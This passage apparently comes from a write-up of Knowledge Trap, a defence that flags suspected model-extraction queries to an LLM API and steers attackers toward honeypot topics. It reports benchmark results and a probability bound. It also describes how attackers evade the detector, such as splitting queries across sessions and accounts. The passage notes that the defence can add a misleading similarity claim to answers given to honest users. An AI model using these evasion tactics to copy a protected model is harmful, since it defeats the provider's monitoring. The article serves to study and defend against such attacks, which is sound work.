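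1. Give each query a suspicion score, which rises with long questions, words such as "define" and "explain", and the number of queries in the session.
2. If the score exceeds 0.6, answer normally but add a sentence mentioning a honeypot topic.
3. If the attacker asks about that topic, return its prepared answer, which mentions three more honeypot topics.

In the main tests of Knowledge Trap, the attacker sent 500 queries to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and trained a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, on the answers. Averaged over five medical, financial and legal benchmarks, the copy agreed with GPT-4.1 on 44.0% of questions without a defence and 37.8% with Knowledge Trap. On the medical benchmark MedQA, agreement fell from 62.3% to 54.1%. HoneypotNet and output perturbation reduced the five-benchmark average only to 42.4% and 42.6%, respectively.

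They also prove a lower bound on the share of queries that go to the honeypot. If the attacker has F other topics to choose from, the defender adds k honeypot topics and n queries remain, the bound is

1 − (1 − k/(F + k))ⁿ.

This is the chance that at least one of n random choices lands on a honeypot topic, not the share of choices that do. In a medical test with 200 queries, 90.5% of the queries made after detection went to the honeypot. With more queries, the attacker begins to exhaust the honeypot, and the reduction in agreement shrank from 11.3 percentage points at 1,000 queries to 8.1 at 2,000.

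The defence raised no false alarms on 8,242 honest queries. But those queries were benchmark questions, and real customers may send longer series that look more like an attack. In a separate test with heavy users, 95% of suspicion scores were at most 0.57, just below the threshold. The score also depends on the attacker's total number of queries, which an operator would have to guess.

A false alarm does less harm here than a false answer from adaptive misinformation, because the customer still gets the normal answer. It can still do some harm, because one of the added sentences says the mechanism under discussion "shares similarities with" the honeypot topic. For example, the added text may describe an obsolete medical theory correctly but falsely claim that it is similar to a modern treatment.

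How well the steering works depends on how the attacker chooses questions. The table gives results for MedQA with 500 queries.

| How the attacker chooses questions | Reduction in agreement | Queries spent on the honeypot |
|---|---|---|
| Follows terms in the previous answer | 7.8 points | 75.5% |
| Picks the most uncertain items from a fixed pool | 4.4 points | 29.8% |
| Writes questions where the copy's training loss is high | 2.6 points | 15.5% |
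| Uses a list fixed in advance | 2.7 points | 20.0% |
| Imitates ordinary questions | 0.9 points | 7.7% |

The last reduction is smaller than its standard deviation of 1.1 points, so the defence may do nothing against ordinary-looking questions. These questions trigger the detector less often, and the attacker doesn't follow the terms in the answers.

Dai and Dong also tested attackers who knew about the defence. Removing the added sentences helped these attackers only slightly, because the wording varied. Discarding answers that seemed irrelevant backfired because it also removed genuine answers, and agreement fell by up to 15.8 points. Splitting the queries among 20 sessions worked much better, because each session began with a low suspicion score. Agreement then fell by only 1.1 points, with a standard deviation of 1.4. Dai and Dong suggest adding up suspicion across an account's sessions,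 which would counter this tactic only if the attacker doesn't also use several accounts.
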